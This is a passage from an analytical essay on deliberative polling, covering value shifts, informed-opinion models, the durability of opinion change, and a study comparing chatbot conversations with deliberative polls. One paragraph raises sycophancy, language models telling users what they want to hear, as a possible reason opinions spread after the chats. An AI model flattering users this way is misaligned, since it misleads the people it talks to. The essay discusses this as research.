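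The two percentages are close, but they come from votes on different questions. The referendum was about the constitution, although the government had already said what law it would propose. A better comparison is the assembly's vote on whether to keep the ban unchanged, in which 87 percent of members opposed keeping it. By that measure, the assembly and the public both favored reform, but the assembly's majority was about 20 points larger.

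The referendum was not an independent test either, because voters had heard what the assembly recommended and some may have trusted it. Others had made up their minds years earlier. The assembly's votes also don't show how far its members had changed their minds. Ireland shows that an assembly can reach a conclusion that the wider public will accept after a long debate, even on a deeply divisive issue, but not that either group had moved toward its reflective views.

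### Does deliberation favor certain values?

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suspected that supporters of deliberative democracy wanted particular political outcomes. He wrote that he sensed "a power grab by the articulate class." Critics on the left have had similar suspicions. The economist Dean Baker called a series of forums on the American budget a "propaganda exercise," partly because it had a conservative funder.

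Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010), in *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, tried to test such suspicions. They collected 65 survey statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Denmark and Australia. Two or three coders, who did not know what the researchers expected to find, rated how strongly each statement expressed each of five values. For example, a statement counted as cosmopolitan if it favored cooperation across national borders. The researchers then calculated whether agreement rose more on statements that scored higher on each value.

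| Value | Correlation with change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Liberalism (as opposed to conservatism) | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism | 0.17 |
| Collectivism (as opposed to individualism) | 0.11 |

A correlation of 0 would mean no relationship, and 1 a perfect one. There was no sign of a general shift to the left or right. But with 65 statements, the margin of error for the correlation with liberalism runs from about −0.23 to 0.26, so a modest shift in either direction is still possible.

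The evidence for the other values is weak. Cosmopolitanism accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in how agreement changed. Gastil and colleagues describe the correlation with collectivism as marginally significant, with a probability of 0.09 that chance alone would produce it. The 0.09 appears to be an error, because a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements gives a probability of about 0.19.

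Gastil and colleagues found their strongest results when they separated 25 empirical statements, about how the world works, from statements of opinion and policy recommendations. Among the empirical statements, the correlation was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Participants had apparently become more willing to believe, for example, that free trade creates jobs. But the researchers made this division only after seeing their first results, and it left them with very small samples.

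The study's main flaw is that it covers only statements on which opinion changed significantly, because Fishkin's center had published no others. Suppose organizers ask 100 questions, and opinion hardly moves on 90, moves toward equality on seven and away from it on three. A study of only the ten that changed would find a clear lean toward equality, even though deliberation usually made little difference. Leaving out the small changes also tends to exaggerate correlations. But it could hide a slight drift in one direction on every question, because no single change would be significant.

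The statements also overlap. Twelve of the 65 are about Britain's or Denmark's relationship with the European Union and its currency. If one group of Britons came to like the EU better at one event, that could count as several pieces of evidence for cosmopolitanism. Eight more are about which source of electricity to pursue first, and when more people put efficiency first, fewer can put renewables first. The 65 statements therefore provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated statements would.

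Later deliberative polls partly fit the pattern. Europolis participants became friendlier to immigration. At America in One Room, participants from both parties became more favorable to refugees and to a Pacific trade agreement, which looks cosmopolitan. But they also became less favorable to a $15 minimum wage and government bonds for newborns, which counts against a general shift toward equality or collective provision. In Tanzania, support fell for cash payments to households and rose for social services, which looks collectivist.

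These results make a consistent shift toward cosmopolitan views more plausible than one toward egalitarian views. A proper test would code every question from every poll, including those on which opinions didn't change, and treat each event as one piece of evidence.

Climate assemblies have often recommended ambitious action, but we can't infer from this that deliberation by itself makes people more concerned about the climate or about fairness. The French government asked its Citizens' Convention for the Climate, which began in 2019, how to cut emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice." The British parliament's climate assembly considered how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Politicians had already chosen both goals, so when members recommended strong measures, they were at least partly answering the question they had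 been given.

### Why opinions might move the same way

The simplest innocent explanation is that participants learn the same facts. Before the Danish poll on the euro, according to Fishkin and Luskin, supporters and opponents of the currency had mostly learned facts that favored their own side. During the weekend, each side learned more of the facts it had missed. People who start with different gaps in their knowledge and fill some of them could well move the same way.

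The Texas results only partly support this explanation. Luskin and colleagues compared participants who had started with similar opinions and checked, on six topics, whether the best informed had moved furthest in the prevailing direction. They had on importing power, competition and using a mix of energy sources. Knowledge made no clear difference on efficiency and renewables. On fossil fuel plants, the best informed moved less toward building them than other participants did, by up to 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. Something other than the facts in the quiz must have contributed to that shift, though participants may have learned relevant facts that the quiz did not cover.

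Better reasons could also move opinions in a consistent direction without any new facts. A voter might already know that renewable energy costs more, but hear for the first time that buying some now could make it cheaper later. Participants in Texas often talked about renewables as this kind of investment. To separate the effect of facts from that of arguments, organizers could give some randomly chosen participants only the factual part of a briefing and give others the arguments as well. Judges from both sides could then rate the arguments without knowing which ones had persuaded people. A shift toward the side with the better-rated arguments would be evidence that good reasons changed opinions, while a shift toward a side whose arguments were merely easier to make would be evidence for the rhetorical asymmetry that Sunstein described in juries.

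Some arguments may never come up. Gastil and colleagues note that certain conservative principles, such as holding people responsible for their own misfortune, are uncomfortable to express in a diverse group. A moderator can make sure a group covers every argument in the briefing, but not that anyone defends an awkward one with conviction. Organizers could check for unspoken arguments by asking participants to write their best arguments anonymously beforehand, then comparing these with what people said aloud.

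Another explanation, priming, is less favorable to deliberation. Gastil and colleagues suggest that speaking on equal terms and looking for the common good may make participants think about equality and cooperation, and so favor policies that fit those values. If so, deliberation should affect answers even on subjects the group did not discuss.

The New Haven experiment offers an unintended test of priming. Sharing tax revenue with neighboring towns is the kind of cooperative policy that priming should favor, yet the groups that discussed the airport in the morning moved toward revenue sharing only after they discussed it in the afternoon. This is evidence against a general priming effect, but it comes from one small event, and a subtler effect could have gone undetected.

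Finally, the organizers may cause opinions to move in a consistent direction through their choice of agenda, experts and briefing. Advisory committees are a serious safeguard against slanted materials. In Texas, they included environmentalists, consumer advocates, the oil industry and large industrial users, who all had to accept the briefing document as fair. *Educated Opinions* (Jones 1997), an account by a consultant at the first three utilities' parent company, reports that the materials went through several rewrites.

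But a committee can agree that a briefing treats the listed options fairly without asking why those options were listed. The first three utilities offered their customers efficiency, imported power, fossil fuels and renewables, but not nuclear power. In Houston and El Paso, participants had to answer the questionnaire as if every option cost the same, according to *Consumer Opinions from Other Parts of the Nation*. This set aside cost, a major drawback of renewables that participants had been learning about. On that assumption, 58 percent of the Houston participants put renewables first after deliberating.

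Participants might not notice such influences. In the Houston poll, 80 percent strongly disagreed that their group leader had often tried to influence the group with his or her own views. That is reassuring about the moderators, but people can only report pressure they are aware of, and participants cannot compare their briefing document with one that a different committee would have written.

The best way to test the organizers' influence would be to divide one random sample between several events on the same question. A team that favored a policy and a team that opposed it would each prepare a briefing and choose a panel, with instructions to be fair, and all participants would answer the same questionnaire. Sanders's proposal to vary the ethos of events is similar. If participants moved the same way whichever team had prepared their event, the organizers' choices probably didn't cause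 the movement. If the direction depended on the team, then even if eight polls agreed perfectly, that might be mainly because the same people had organized them all.

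## Can the outcome be predicted without holding the deliberation?

In Texas, the best predictor of one utility's deliberative poll results was another utility's results. But if a reflective view follows from a person's values and the facts, a researcher should be able to estimate it from an ordinary survey. This estimate wouldn't depend on a briefing document or a choice of experts, so if it matched the result of a real deliberation, the organizers' influence would be a less likely explanation for that result.

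### Informed-opinion models

Since the 1990s, political scientists have used informed-opinion models to estimate what people would think if they knew as much as the best-informed people who are otherwise like them.

Suppose 70 percent of the public know little about politics, and 40 percent of them support a policy. The other 30 percent know a lot, and 60 percent of them support it. Actual support is 46 percent (0.7 × 40 plus 0.3 × 60). If the first group would answer like the second after learning as much, support in an informed public would be 60 percent.

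This version is too crude, because well-informed people also tend to be richer and better educated, and may support the policy for that reason. The models therefore compare people within social groups. With wealth as the only social characteristic, the equation is

support = a + b × K + c × W + d × (K × W)

where K is 1 for people who know a lot and 0 for everyone else, and W is 1 for wealthy people and 0 for everyone else. The last term allows knowledge to make more difference to one group than to the other. The researcher estimates a, b, c and d from the survey, sets K to 1 for everyone, leaves W as it is, and averages the predictions. Real models use many more characteristics and a finer measure of knowledge, usually a short quiz about politics or the interviewer's rating of how well informed the person seemed.

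Here is the same imaginary public, now as a survey of 1,000 people divided by wealth.

| | Know little | Know a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Wealthy | 65% of 200 support it | 70% of 200 support it |
| Everyone else | 30% of 500 support it | 40% of 100 support it |

Overall support is still 46 percent, and the well informed support the policy by 60 to 40. But among the wealthy, support is only five points higher for the well informed than for the less informed, and among everyone else it is ten points higher (a = 0.30, b = 0.10, c = 0.35 and d = −0.05). With K set to 1 for everyone, the model predicts 70 percent support among the 400 wealthy people and 40 percent among the other 600, or 52 percent overall. Wealth therefore accounts for more than half of the apparent rise from 46 to 60 percent.

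The political scientist Larry Bartels applied this method to six American presidential elections in *Uninformed votes* (1996) to test whether voters use shortcuts to choose as they would if fully informed, or whether their errors at least cancel out. Shortcuts were not enough, since the average voter's probability of choosing a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the model's fully informed figure. Much of this difference canceled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. In a later article, *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels put people's actual choices about halfway between fully informed voting and flipping coins.

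Informed-opinion models don't always shift opinion toward the same political side. In American surveys from 1988 and 1992, the public looked more progressive on some issues and more conservative on others than the models predicted it would if everyone were equally well informed. In Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, 51.9 percent voted to leave. In models of a better-informed electorate, that figure falls to as low as 41.3 percent, which would have reversed the result.

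### What the models assume

If the survey in this example had not asked about wealth, the model would have predicted 60 percent instead of 52, and researchers could not have detected the mistake from the data. Wealth is easy to ask about, but people who follow politics may also be more curious, more trusting of experts or more comfortable with abstract argument. Few surveys measure these traits, and people don't acquire them by learning the facts about a policy.

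Opinions can also lead people to learn about an issue. People who care about the climate, for example, read about it and then do well on climate quizzes. French raises this objection to the evidence that better-informed Canadians were more likely to support electoral reform, and it applies to almost any comparison between people who know different amounts.

Even without these problems, the model would estimate the effect of a different kind of knowledge than a deliberative poll provides. Someone who scores well on a political quiz has typically followed the news for years, and along the way has learned what their party thinks and which arguments their friends find convincing. Participants in a deliberative poll have only a few weeks and mostly learn about its topic. In Manchester, participants' general knowledge of politics did not improve, so a model that raises everyone's general knowledge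 simulates a change that did not happen there.

In a 2001 study, the political scientist Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen Americans a specific fact, such as how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and found that it changed their opinions on the policy concerned. Measures of general political knowledge did not adequately capture the effect. The facts had the most influence on people who already knew the most about politics. An informed-opinion model uses these people's answers as its standard, so the standard would have moved if they had learned more.

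Another difficulty is that well-informed people are scarce in some groups. In the example, 100 well-informed people who are not wealthy have to stand in for 600. The model predicts a rise of six points, from 46 to 52 percent, but with a sample of 1,000 the margin of error on that rise is about 5.5 points. With a dozen characteristics instead of one, some combinations would contain hardly any well-informed people, and the estimate would depend on the equation's assumption that knowledge has much the same effect in similar groups.

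### Comparing the models with a real deliberation

Luskin and colleagues see deliberative polling as a way to narrow the gap these models estimate between actual and well-informed opinion. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same people across a range of policy areas and found broadly similar estimates. By both methods, knowledge strongly affected individuals' opinions, but most of these effects canceled out across the public, leaving only modest effects on collective opinion overall. Both methods still indicated substantial collective shifts on a significant minority of issues.

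Sturgis takes this agreement as some support for both methods, which is reasonable because their weaknesses are so different. A slanted briefing can't affect a model based on answers people gave before reading it, and lifelong differences between informed and uninformed people can't explain why the same person gives a different answer after deliberating.

But broad similarity is a fairly easy test when most shifts are small. Suppose deliberation barely moves the average on 16 of 20 questions and moves it a lot on the other four. A forecaster who predicts no change on all 20 will be nearly right on 16, without knowing anything about deliberation. The useful test is whether a model identifies the four large shifts and predicts their direction.

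The Texas polls suggest that an informed-opinion model would sometimes fail to predict the outcome of deliberation. Support for fossil fuel plants rose in the first three polls, although the best-informed participants moved less in that direction than the others did. If informed people in an ordinary survey had also been less favorable than the rest, the model would have predicted a fall in support.

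### Ten minutes with a language model

Another way to predict the result is to give people much less information and argument, and see which way their opinions move. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) did roughly this in *DeliberationBench*, but their aim was to set a standard for judging when a chatbot's influence on its users' opinions is acceptable. They proposed that this influence should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same subject. If it does, a few minutes with a chatbot might also indicate what a weekend of deliberation would do.

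The study used 65 proposals from four deliberative polls that Stanford's center held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. Twenty-nine concerned American policy, such as taxes, energy and voting rules, and came from three events in the America in One Room series. The other 36 concerned the design of AI chatbots and came from the American part of the 2023 Meta forum. The four polls had 2,460 participants in total.

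For the new experiment, the researchers recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person rated the proposals on one randomly assigned topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six language models, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed their assigned topic, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel. The models, all released in 2025, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. The researchers told the models only to keep their names and makers secret, and did not ask them to persuade anyone. Participants could edit a prepared opening message that asked the model to be a discussion partner. Conversations on policy topics lasted ten minutes on average.

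About 44 percent of the people who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, counting movement in either direction.

Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original deliberative poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the conversations. The probability of an association this strong arising by chance was 0.02 for the American policy questions and 0.01 for the chatbot questions. The pattern also held within political parties and among people who started with similar opinions. There was no clear sign of an association for the people who had talked about travel (the corresponding probabilities were 0.46 and 0.26).

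The control group makes it unlikely that using a chatbot or answering the questions twice produced the match. But the controls are weaker evidence than they look, because only about 85 people per topic talked about travel, compared with about 255 who discussed the topic. The controls' average shifts were therefore much noisier, which could hide an association. Testing directly whether the association was stronger among the people who discussed the topic would be more convincing than comparing separate probabilities for the two groups.

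### How strong is the match?

These probabilities measure how surprising the association would be if it were due to chance, not how strong it is. Working backwards from them gives a rough estimate of the correlation, about 0.43 for the American policy questions and 0.42 for the chatbot questions, assuming that the proposals were independent of one another and that the researchers used a standard test. The true correlations could well be higher, because proposals on the same topic overlap, and a test that allows for the overlap needs a stronger correlation to reach the same significance level.

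A correlation of 0.43 means the shifts in the conversations account for about 18 percent of the variation in the polls' shifts. If opinions were equally likely to rise or fall, and the shifts followed a bell curve, a forecaster who relied on the conversations would get the direction right about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Hewitt and colleagues note that both sets of averages contain sampling error, which makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

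Real deliberative polls predict one another better than this. On the six Texas topics in the table above, the correlations between the shifts in the first three polls were 0.62, 0.79 and 0.89. Six topics are very few, and the three polls had nearly the same questionnaire and many of the same organizers. But even a neighboring poll's results leave much uncertainty, so it is unreasonable to expect a ten-minute chat to match a poll perfectly.

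Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that they have to assume a different random sample would not have changed its mind in dramatically different ways. They regard a zero or negative correlation as a reason for concern, but they do not regard a correlation of 1 as ideal. They also advise developers against training models to score well on the benchmark, since a chatbot might sometimes influence people for the better by moving them the opposite way from a poll.

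Hewitt and colleagues also caution that a chatbot could move people in the same direction as a poll by giving them faulty or one-sided arguments, and the correlation would look the same. Poll organizers can influence opinions too because, as they concede, someone has to choose what goes into a briefing. The writers of briefings and the language models may have learned from much the same articles and reports. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence about people's reflective views than agreement between independent sources would be.

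The models' training data may have included some of the results. All four deliberative polls took place before the companies released these models, and Fishkin and his co-authors had published findings from the 2019 event by 2021. Nobody told the models to reproduce those findings, but a chatbot trained on reports that informed Americans turned against baby bonds might describe the policy differently. To test whether conversations can forecast a poll, researchers would have to hold the conversations first, publish their predictions, and then run the deliberation.

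Any forecasting method also has to do better than simple rules, such as predicting that opinion will move further in its initial direction. At America in One Room in 2019, that rule would have been right on about two-thirds of the 26 most polarized proposals, close to the 64 percent accuracy estimated for the conversations, without requiring any conversations. But it would have failed in the 372 small groups that Luskin and colleagues studied, where opinion moved that way slightly less than half the time.

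### Direction, size and spread

On this evidence, researchers can predict the direction of some average shifts better than chance, but not yet their size. The correlation in *DeliberationBench* cannot show whether the sizes matched, because it would be the same if every shift in the conversations were a tenth as large. It also doesn't guarantee that the directions agree. If three proposals gained one, two and three points in a deliberative poll and lost three, two and one in conversations, the correlation would be perfect even though every shift was in the opposite direction. Kroner Dale and colleagues say that opinions tended to shift in the same direction, but a count of how often they did would be easier to interpret than a correlation.

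The conversations did not reproduce what deliberation did to the spread of opinion. In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on the 0-to-10 scale. After the conversations it was 0.03 points wider, a difference well within the range of chance. The standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 in the polls, but rose by 0.11 in the conversations on American policy and by 0.10 in those on chatbots. (The increase was not significantly different from the change in the control group.)

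Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this may be due to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear. A model would then give supporters of a tax more arguments for it and opponents more arguments against it, but average opinion could still move toward the better arguments. Their experiment did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the participants never met anyone from the other party. The benchmark also omits immigration, because the researchers thought the relevant facts had changed since 2019. Immigration was one of the subjects on which Republicans in Dallas had moved furthest toward Democrats, so the full difference between deliberating together for a weekend and chatting alone with a model may be larger.

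Other deliberative polls give no simple rule for predicting the spread of opinions, because opinions in the 2022 Meta forum converged on some questions and spread out on others. Goyal and colleagues found that deliberation there also changed who agreed with whom, which a forecast of the average and the spread would miss. An informed-opinion model predicts the opinion of each social group, and so the gap between groups, but it gives two people with the same recorded characteristics the same prediction even if their values differ.

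Individuals' opinions are even harder to predict. Even in that forum's control group, which did not deliberate, people's first answers only weakly predicted their second. Kroner Dale and colleagues plan to develop simulated users to replace human participants in routine tests of new chatbots, and to check the simulations against experiments with real people. But a simulation could match the average opinions in those experiments and still get most participants' opinions wrong.

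## Do the changed opinions last?

Ten months after the weekend in Dallas, most of the change in participants' policy opinions had disappeared. The organizers of America in One Room surveyed the participants and the control group three more times: in July 2020, shortly before the presidential election that November, and just after it. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

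They averaged each person's answers on the 26 most polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives the participants' average scores.

| Issue | Before | End of weekend | July 2020 | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
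| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The three large shifts mostly disappeared. Opinions on health care hardly moved back, but they had shifted by only a quarter of a point.

A third of the overall shift remained, a statistically significant amount. But after allowing for changes in the control group over the same ten months, Fishkin and colleagues reported that the long-term effects "appear to wash out." So part of the apparent lasting effect was probably a change that also occurred among people who didn't take part. The warmer feelings between Democrats and Republicans also faded. In PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a summary for the general public, the researchers say that participants had "for the most part reverted back" in both respects. That fairly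 describes the averages, but some participants may not have returned to their original answers.

### Votes a year later

Participants and controls still differed in how they planned to vote just before the election. Among participants, 59.5 percent intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. Among controls, the gap was 4 points (44.6 to 40.8 percent).

The weekend can't explain all of this difference, because the two groups already differed before it. Participants' average policy score started out 0.33 points more liberal than the controls', a gap larger than the 0.27 points the weekend moved them. Participants were also better educated, and less likely to be white, married or homeowners.

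For a fairer comparison, Fishkin and colleagues worked out how the control group's characteristics and opinions in 2019 predicted their voting intentions in 2020, then applied the same formula to the participants. Its predictions were about right for most of them. But participants who had started slightly left of center, with scores from 3 to 5, were more likely to favor Biden than the formula predicted. The difference was concentrated among women and people without a college degree.

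The researchers' explanation is that deliberation made people more engaged in politics, which they call a "civic awakening." In 2020 participants followed the campaign more closely than controls did and were more likely to think their own political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their scores on these two questions had not improved by the end of the weekend in Dallas, so they must have learned the answers later on their own.

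To estimate how much engagement mattered, the researchers used a method called causal mediation analysis. In its simplest form, it multiplies two numbers:

indirect effect = effect of the event on engagement × effect of engagement on voting

By this method, following the campaign made participants about 2.5 percentage points more likely to intend to vote. Confidence in their own opinions added 1.2 points and political knowledge 0.9. None of the three had a clear effect on whether people chose Biden, but the leftward shift in policy opinions over the weekend made them about 1.8 points more likely to do so, or 4.9 points among those who had started slightly left of center. Asking participants again after the election gave broadly similar results, although the effect of confidence disappeared. Public records of who had voted also supported the main findings.

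These effects are small next to the 15-point difference in support for Biden. Much of the remaining difference presumably existed before anyone went to Dallas. The method also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both engagement and voting, which is doubtful. People who follow campaigns closely may be likely to vote anyway, in which case the estimates are too high.

The evidence on turnout is weaker than it first appears. About 91 percent of participants named Biden or Trump, compared with 86 percent of controls, but about 5 percent of each group said they would not vote or would support a minor candidate. The difference comes from people who didn't know or didn't answer, who made up 4 percent of participants and 10 percent of controls.

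Fishkin and colleagues also found that policy opinions predicted votes more strongly among participants than among controls, and they take this as a sign that deliberation makes people vote according to their policy views. It may well do so, but the link was not especially strong for the opinions people formed in Dallas. It was stronger among participants than among controls by 0.92 for the opinions participants held beforehand, 0.78 for those they held at the end of the weekend and 1.08 for those they held the following July. The differences between these figures are well within the range of chance, but if considered opinions had guided the votes, one would expect the end-of-weekend figure to be the largest.

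The same researchers followed up a larger event on climate and energy, described in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues. In 2021, 962 Americans deliberated online in 104 small groups, and another 661 people served as controls. Software, rather than human moderators, managed the queue of speakers and prompted people who had said nothing. Opinions moved mostly toward doing more about climate change.

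A year later, before the 2022 congressional elections, the researchers asked participants and controls how important various issues were to their vote. Among people who gave climate the highest importance, participants were about 10 points more likely than controls to want the Democrats to control Congress, but among those who gave it no importance, participants were 23 points less likely to want this. The researchers found no such pattern for crime or threats to democracy, which the event had not covered. So deliberation apparently tied people's votes more closely to the issue they had discussed, without moving everyone toward one party.

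One weakness is that the researchers measured importance after the event. Someone who has discussed climate change at length and still considers it unimportant differs from someone in the control group who has never thought much about it, and this may explain part of the 23-point difference.

The article compares policy opinions only before and just after the event, so it doesn't show whether the changes lasted. Some changes in belief apparently did last. For example, participants had become more inclined to accept that human emissions cause warming. The researchers estimate that the change in these beliefs over the full year raised the importance people gave to climate by 0.10 points on a 0-to-10 scale, which is statistically significant but tiny.

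### Other follow-ups

The changes in Manchester may have lasted better. According to *Information and punitiveness*, a study of Irish attitudes to sentencing that cites Hough and Park's *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (2002), the shift toward leniency lasted for many months. But the Manchester poll had no control group, so we can't rule out that the rest of the country also became more lenient over the same period.

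A randomized experiment on attitudes to punishment had the opposite result. People's attitudes changed significantly right after they took part, but nine months later the changes had gone, and participants no longer differed significantly from the controls. In another study, opinions on two policies changed during a deliberation, and both changes remained six months later. With so few follow-ups, on different topics and at different intervals, nobody can say how quickly such changes typically fade.

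In Sanders's figures from Europolis, support for fighting climate change at the economy's expense was still higher in August than at recruitment, but had fallen back to about its level when participants arrived. Participants seem to have kept the change they made at home, while reading and talking to friends, but not the change they made near Brussels. Perhaps people hold on to an opinion more easily in the surroundings where they formed it, though a retest effect from the first interview could also produce the pattern.

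Knowledge seems to last longer than opinions. Involve reports that three months after the Danish poll on the euro, participants still knew what they had learned, including the other side's arguments. Denmark had rejected the euro in a referendum by then, so the campaign had probably refreshed their memories. In a study of a citizens' panel, members' knowledge and civic engagement kept increasing until the last survey, two and a half years after the event.

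In *Temporary and lasting*, Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy Schlemmer (2022) returned to the participants in a Hungarian deliberative poll after a year and also surveyed people who had not taken part. They argue that deliberation would be a useful tool for collective decisions if the knowledge people gained from it lasted, and that it might ease social tensions if it led people to take others' positions into account. Both effects would be worthwhile even if nobody's position changed permanently.

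If people still know what they learned but have returned to their old opinions, then that knowledge alone did not support the new ones. This would make it harder to claim that deliberation moved them toward reflective views.

### People who stop replying

Dropout is unlikely to explain the difference in voting intentions between participants and controls in America in One Room. Of the 523 participants, 491 answered the follow-up in July 2020 and 463 answered in October. The control group shrank from 844 to 776, and then to 710. But the remaining participants and controls differed in education, party and initial policy score by about as much as the full groups had.

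The absence of 32 participants in July can't have hidden much lasting change in policy opinions either. Even if they had kept one point more of their change than everyone else, including them would have moved the average by only 0.06.

Smaller studies are more vulnerable to bias from who answers the follow-up survey. A one-day event on energy policy in Idaho, which found few significant changes in average opinion, had 61 participants at the end and 44 in a survey eight months later. In a hypothetical study of 60 people, suppose exactly half keep their new opinion. If those 30 remember the event fondly and 27 of them reply, but only 17 of the other 30 do, the survey would show that 61 percent had kept their new opinion. A survey could also understate how many people kept their new opinion, if committed partisans are both the most willing to answer political surveys and the quickest to return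 to their party's position.

### Why opinions go back

The change may have been shallow in the first place. Perhaps participants agreed with the last good argument they heard and never connected it to anything else they believed. If so, the new opinions should fade within weeks, regardless of the news, and people who can explain why they changed their minds should keep the change longer. The surveys from Dallas can't show how fast opinions faded, because the researchers didn't survey participants between September 2019 and July 2020.

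Fishkin and colleagues put more weight on participants' surroundings after the event. Memories fade, people return to their usual friends and media, and these participants also lived through a bitter election campaign. Luskin and colleagues had similarly called the Manchester event a mild intervention that could not fully make up for "a lifetime's inattention." If this explanation is right, people should drift back toward their own party's position in particular, and those with friends in both parties should drift less.

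The loss of warm feelings toward the other party fits this explanation. So does a study of Europolis in which the political scientists Smets and Isernia compared several theories of how attitudes change. They found that people's existing leanings mattered more than a purely deliberative theory would predict, although how they mattered depended on the issue. Those leanings presumably remain after the weekend, when the briefing and the moderator are gone.

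New events could also have given participants good reasons to change their minds again. A pandemic began between the two surveys, and it could reasonably have changed someone's views on health care or trade. If this explains the reversal, opinions should move in whatever direction the new events support, which need not be back to where they started, and the control group's opinions should move too.

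But events that affect everyone equally can't remove the difference between participants and controls. Suppose participants leave Dallas one point more liberal than the controls, and the news then moves everybody half a point to the right. The gap is still one point. Events could close it only by undermining something that only the participants had come to believe, or by persuading the controls of what participants already thought. On foreign policy, the participants themselves moved back by 0.84 points, so the controls catching up can't be the whole explanation. New events are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for that issue.

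The researchers who ran the randomized experiment on punishment had another explanation for the immediate change: people's relationship to the task was different. Someone who has spent hours on a problem may answer as if she were responsible for the decision, but nine months later she may answer as an annoyed newspaper reader. *Information and punitiveness* makes a related argument, that most people have both punitive and tolerant attitudes, and that the punitive ones are "no less real" than those they express after deliberating. If so, the considered opinion should disappear almost as soon as people leave the role of decision-maker, and return when somebody puts them back in it.

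An experiment could help separate these explanations. Before a follow-up survey, organizers would send a randomly chosen half of the participants a one-page summary of the main arguments on both sides. If these people returned to the opinions they held at the end of the event and the others did not, the others had probably forgotten the arguments or slipped out of the role. If the summary made no difference, participants had more likely changed their minds again. The control group would need the same summary, because it might persuade people who had never deliberated.

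### Does a reflective view have to be stable?

Suppose a Republican arrived in Dallas wanting fewer refugees, left wanting more, and by July wanted fewer again. We have to decide whether the opinion she left with or the one she held in July is better evidence of her reflective view.

There is a case for trusting the opinion she returned to. Her values and most of the facts about refugees probably changed little in ten months, so an opinion based on them should not have changed much either. Converse took instability over two years as a sign that people had no real opinion, and it would be inconsistent to apply that standard to people's ordinary answers but not to the answers they give after deliberating. By July she had also had longer to think. A weekend among likable strangers may have changed her opinion more than she would have changed it by herself, and her July answer may have corrected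 for that.

One argument is that participants who return to their earlier opinions have forgotten what they learned while deliberating. A juror may doubt a verdict a year after the trial, when she can no longer recall the evidence, but we would still trust the judgment she made with the evidence in front of her. Fishkin and colleagues take this position about public consultation. They want to know what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with the competing arguments, so they don't regard later reversion as a failure. They do admit that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes deliberation will change society.

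The juror argument seems right, but only for people who have forgotten the arguments they heard. Their return to their old opinions isn't evidence against the ones they held on Sunday. No one has shown, though, that forgetting is why opinions in Dallas went back.

Stability also can't show that an opinion is reflective, because a prejudice can be stable. For an Irish television program in 2007, 104 members of the public chose a sentence for a rapist after hearing a short summary of the crime. They then watched actors re-enact parts of the trial and learned that the man had no previous convictions, had suffered sexual abuse as a child and said he felt great remorse. They also heard the victim's account of what the attack had done to her. The median sentence was ten years both before and after the re-enactment.

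*Information and punitiveness* offers several explanations. The audience was unusually worried about crime, and some of its members may have been too prejudiced for new information to move them. But the crime was also exceptionally violent, and a thoughtful person could decide that the offender's history did not justify a shorter sentence. The program allowed little time for discussion, so it was not a full test of deliberation. It still shows that an unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because a prejudiced viewer and a thoughtful one could both have answered "ten years" twice.

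Checking whether the same person reaches the same opinion a second time would be a more useful test than checking whether the opinion persists. Organizers could invite participants back after a year, with a new briefing, new experts and different small groups. If the Republican again came to favor admitting more refugees, and for similar reasons, her drift in between would look like forgetting. If she came to a different conclusion, there would be little reason to treat either answer as her reflective view. A prejudiced person might also pass this test by giving the same answer every time, so the quality of the opinion would need a separate test.

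## Are the changed opinions better considered, or only different?

Nobody can observe a reflective view, so researchers have looked for indirect signs of quality, such as whether people's opinions fit together or whether people know that they have changed their minds. Researchers can check these signs without deciding which opinions are correct, so they can use them on controversial subjects, but a mistaken opinion can also show these signs.

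### Do a person's opinions fit together?

Political scientists use Converse's term "constraint" for the consistency among a person's attitudes. They usually measure it across a whole sample, by how strongly answers to related questions correlate. If people who want shorter prison sentences also tend to want more help for released prisoners, one answer helps predict the other, and constraint is high.

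Sturgis, Roberts and Allum (2005), in *A different take on the deliberative poll*, compared the correlations between participants' opinions on related questions before and after deliberation in five British polls from the 1990s. The results were mixed, so we can't count on deliberation to make opinions more consistent.

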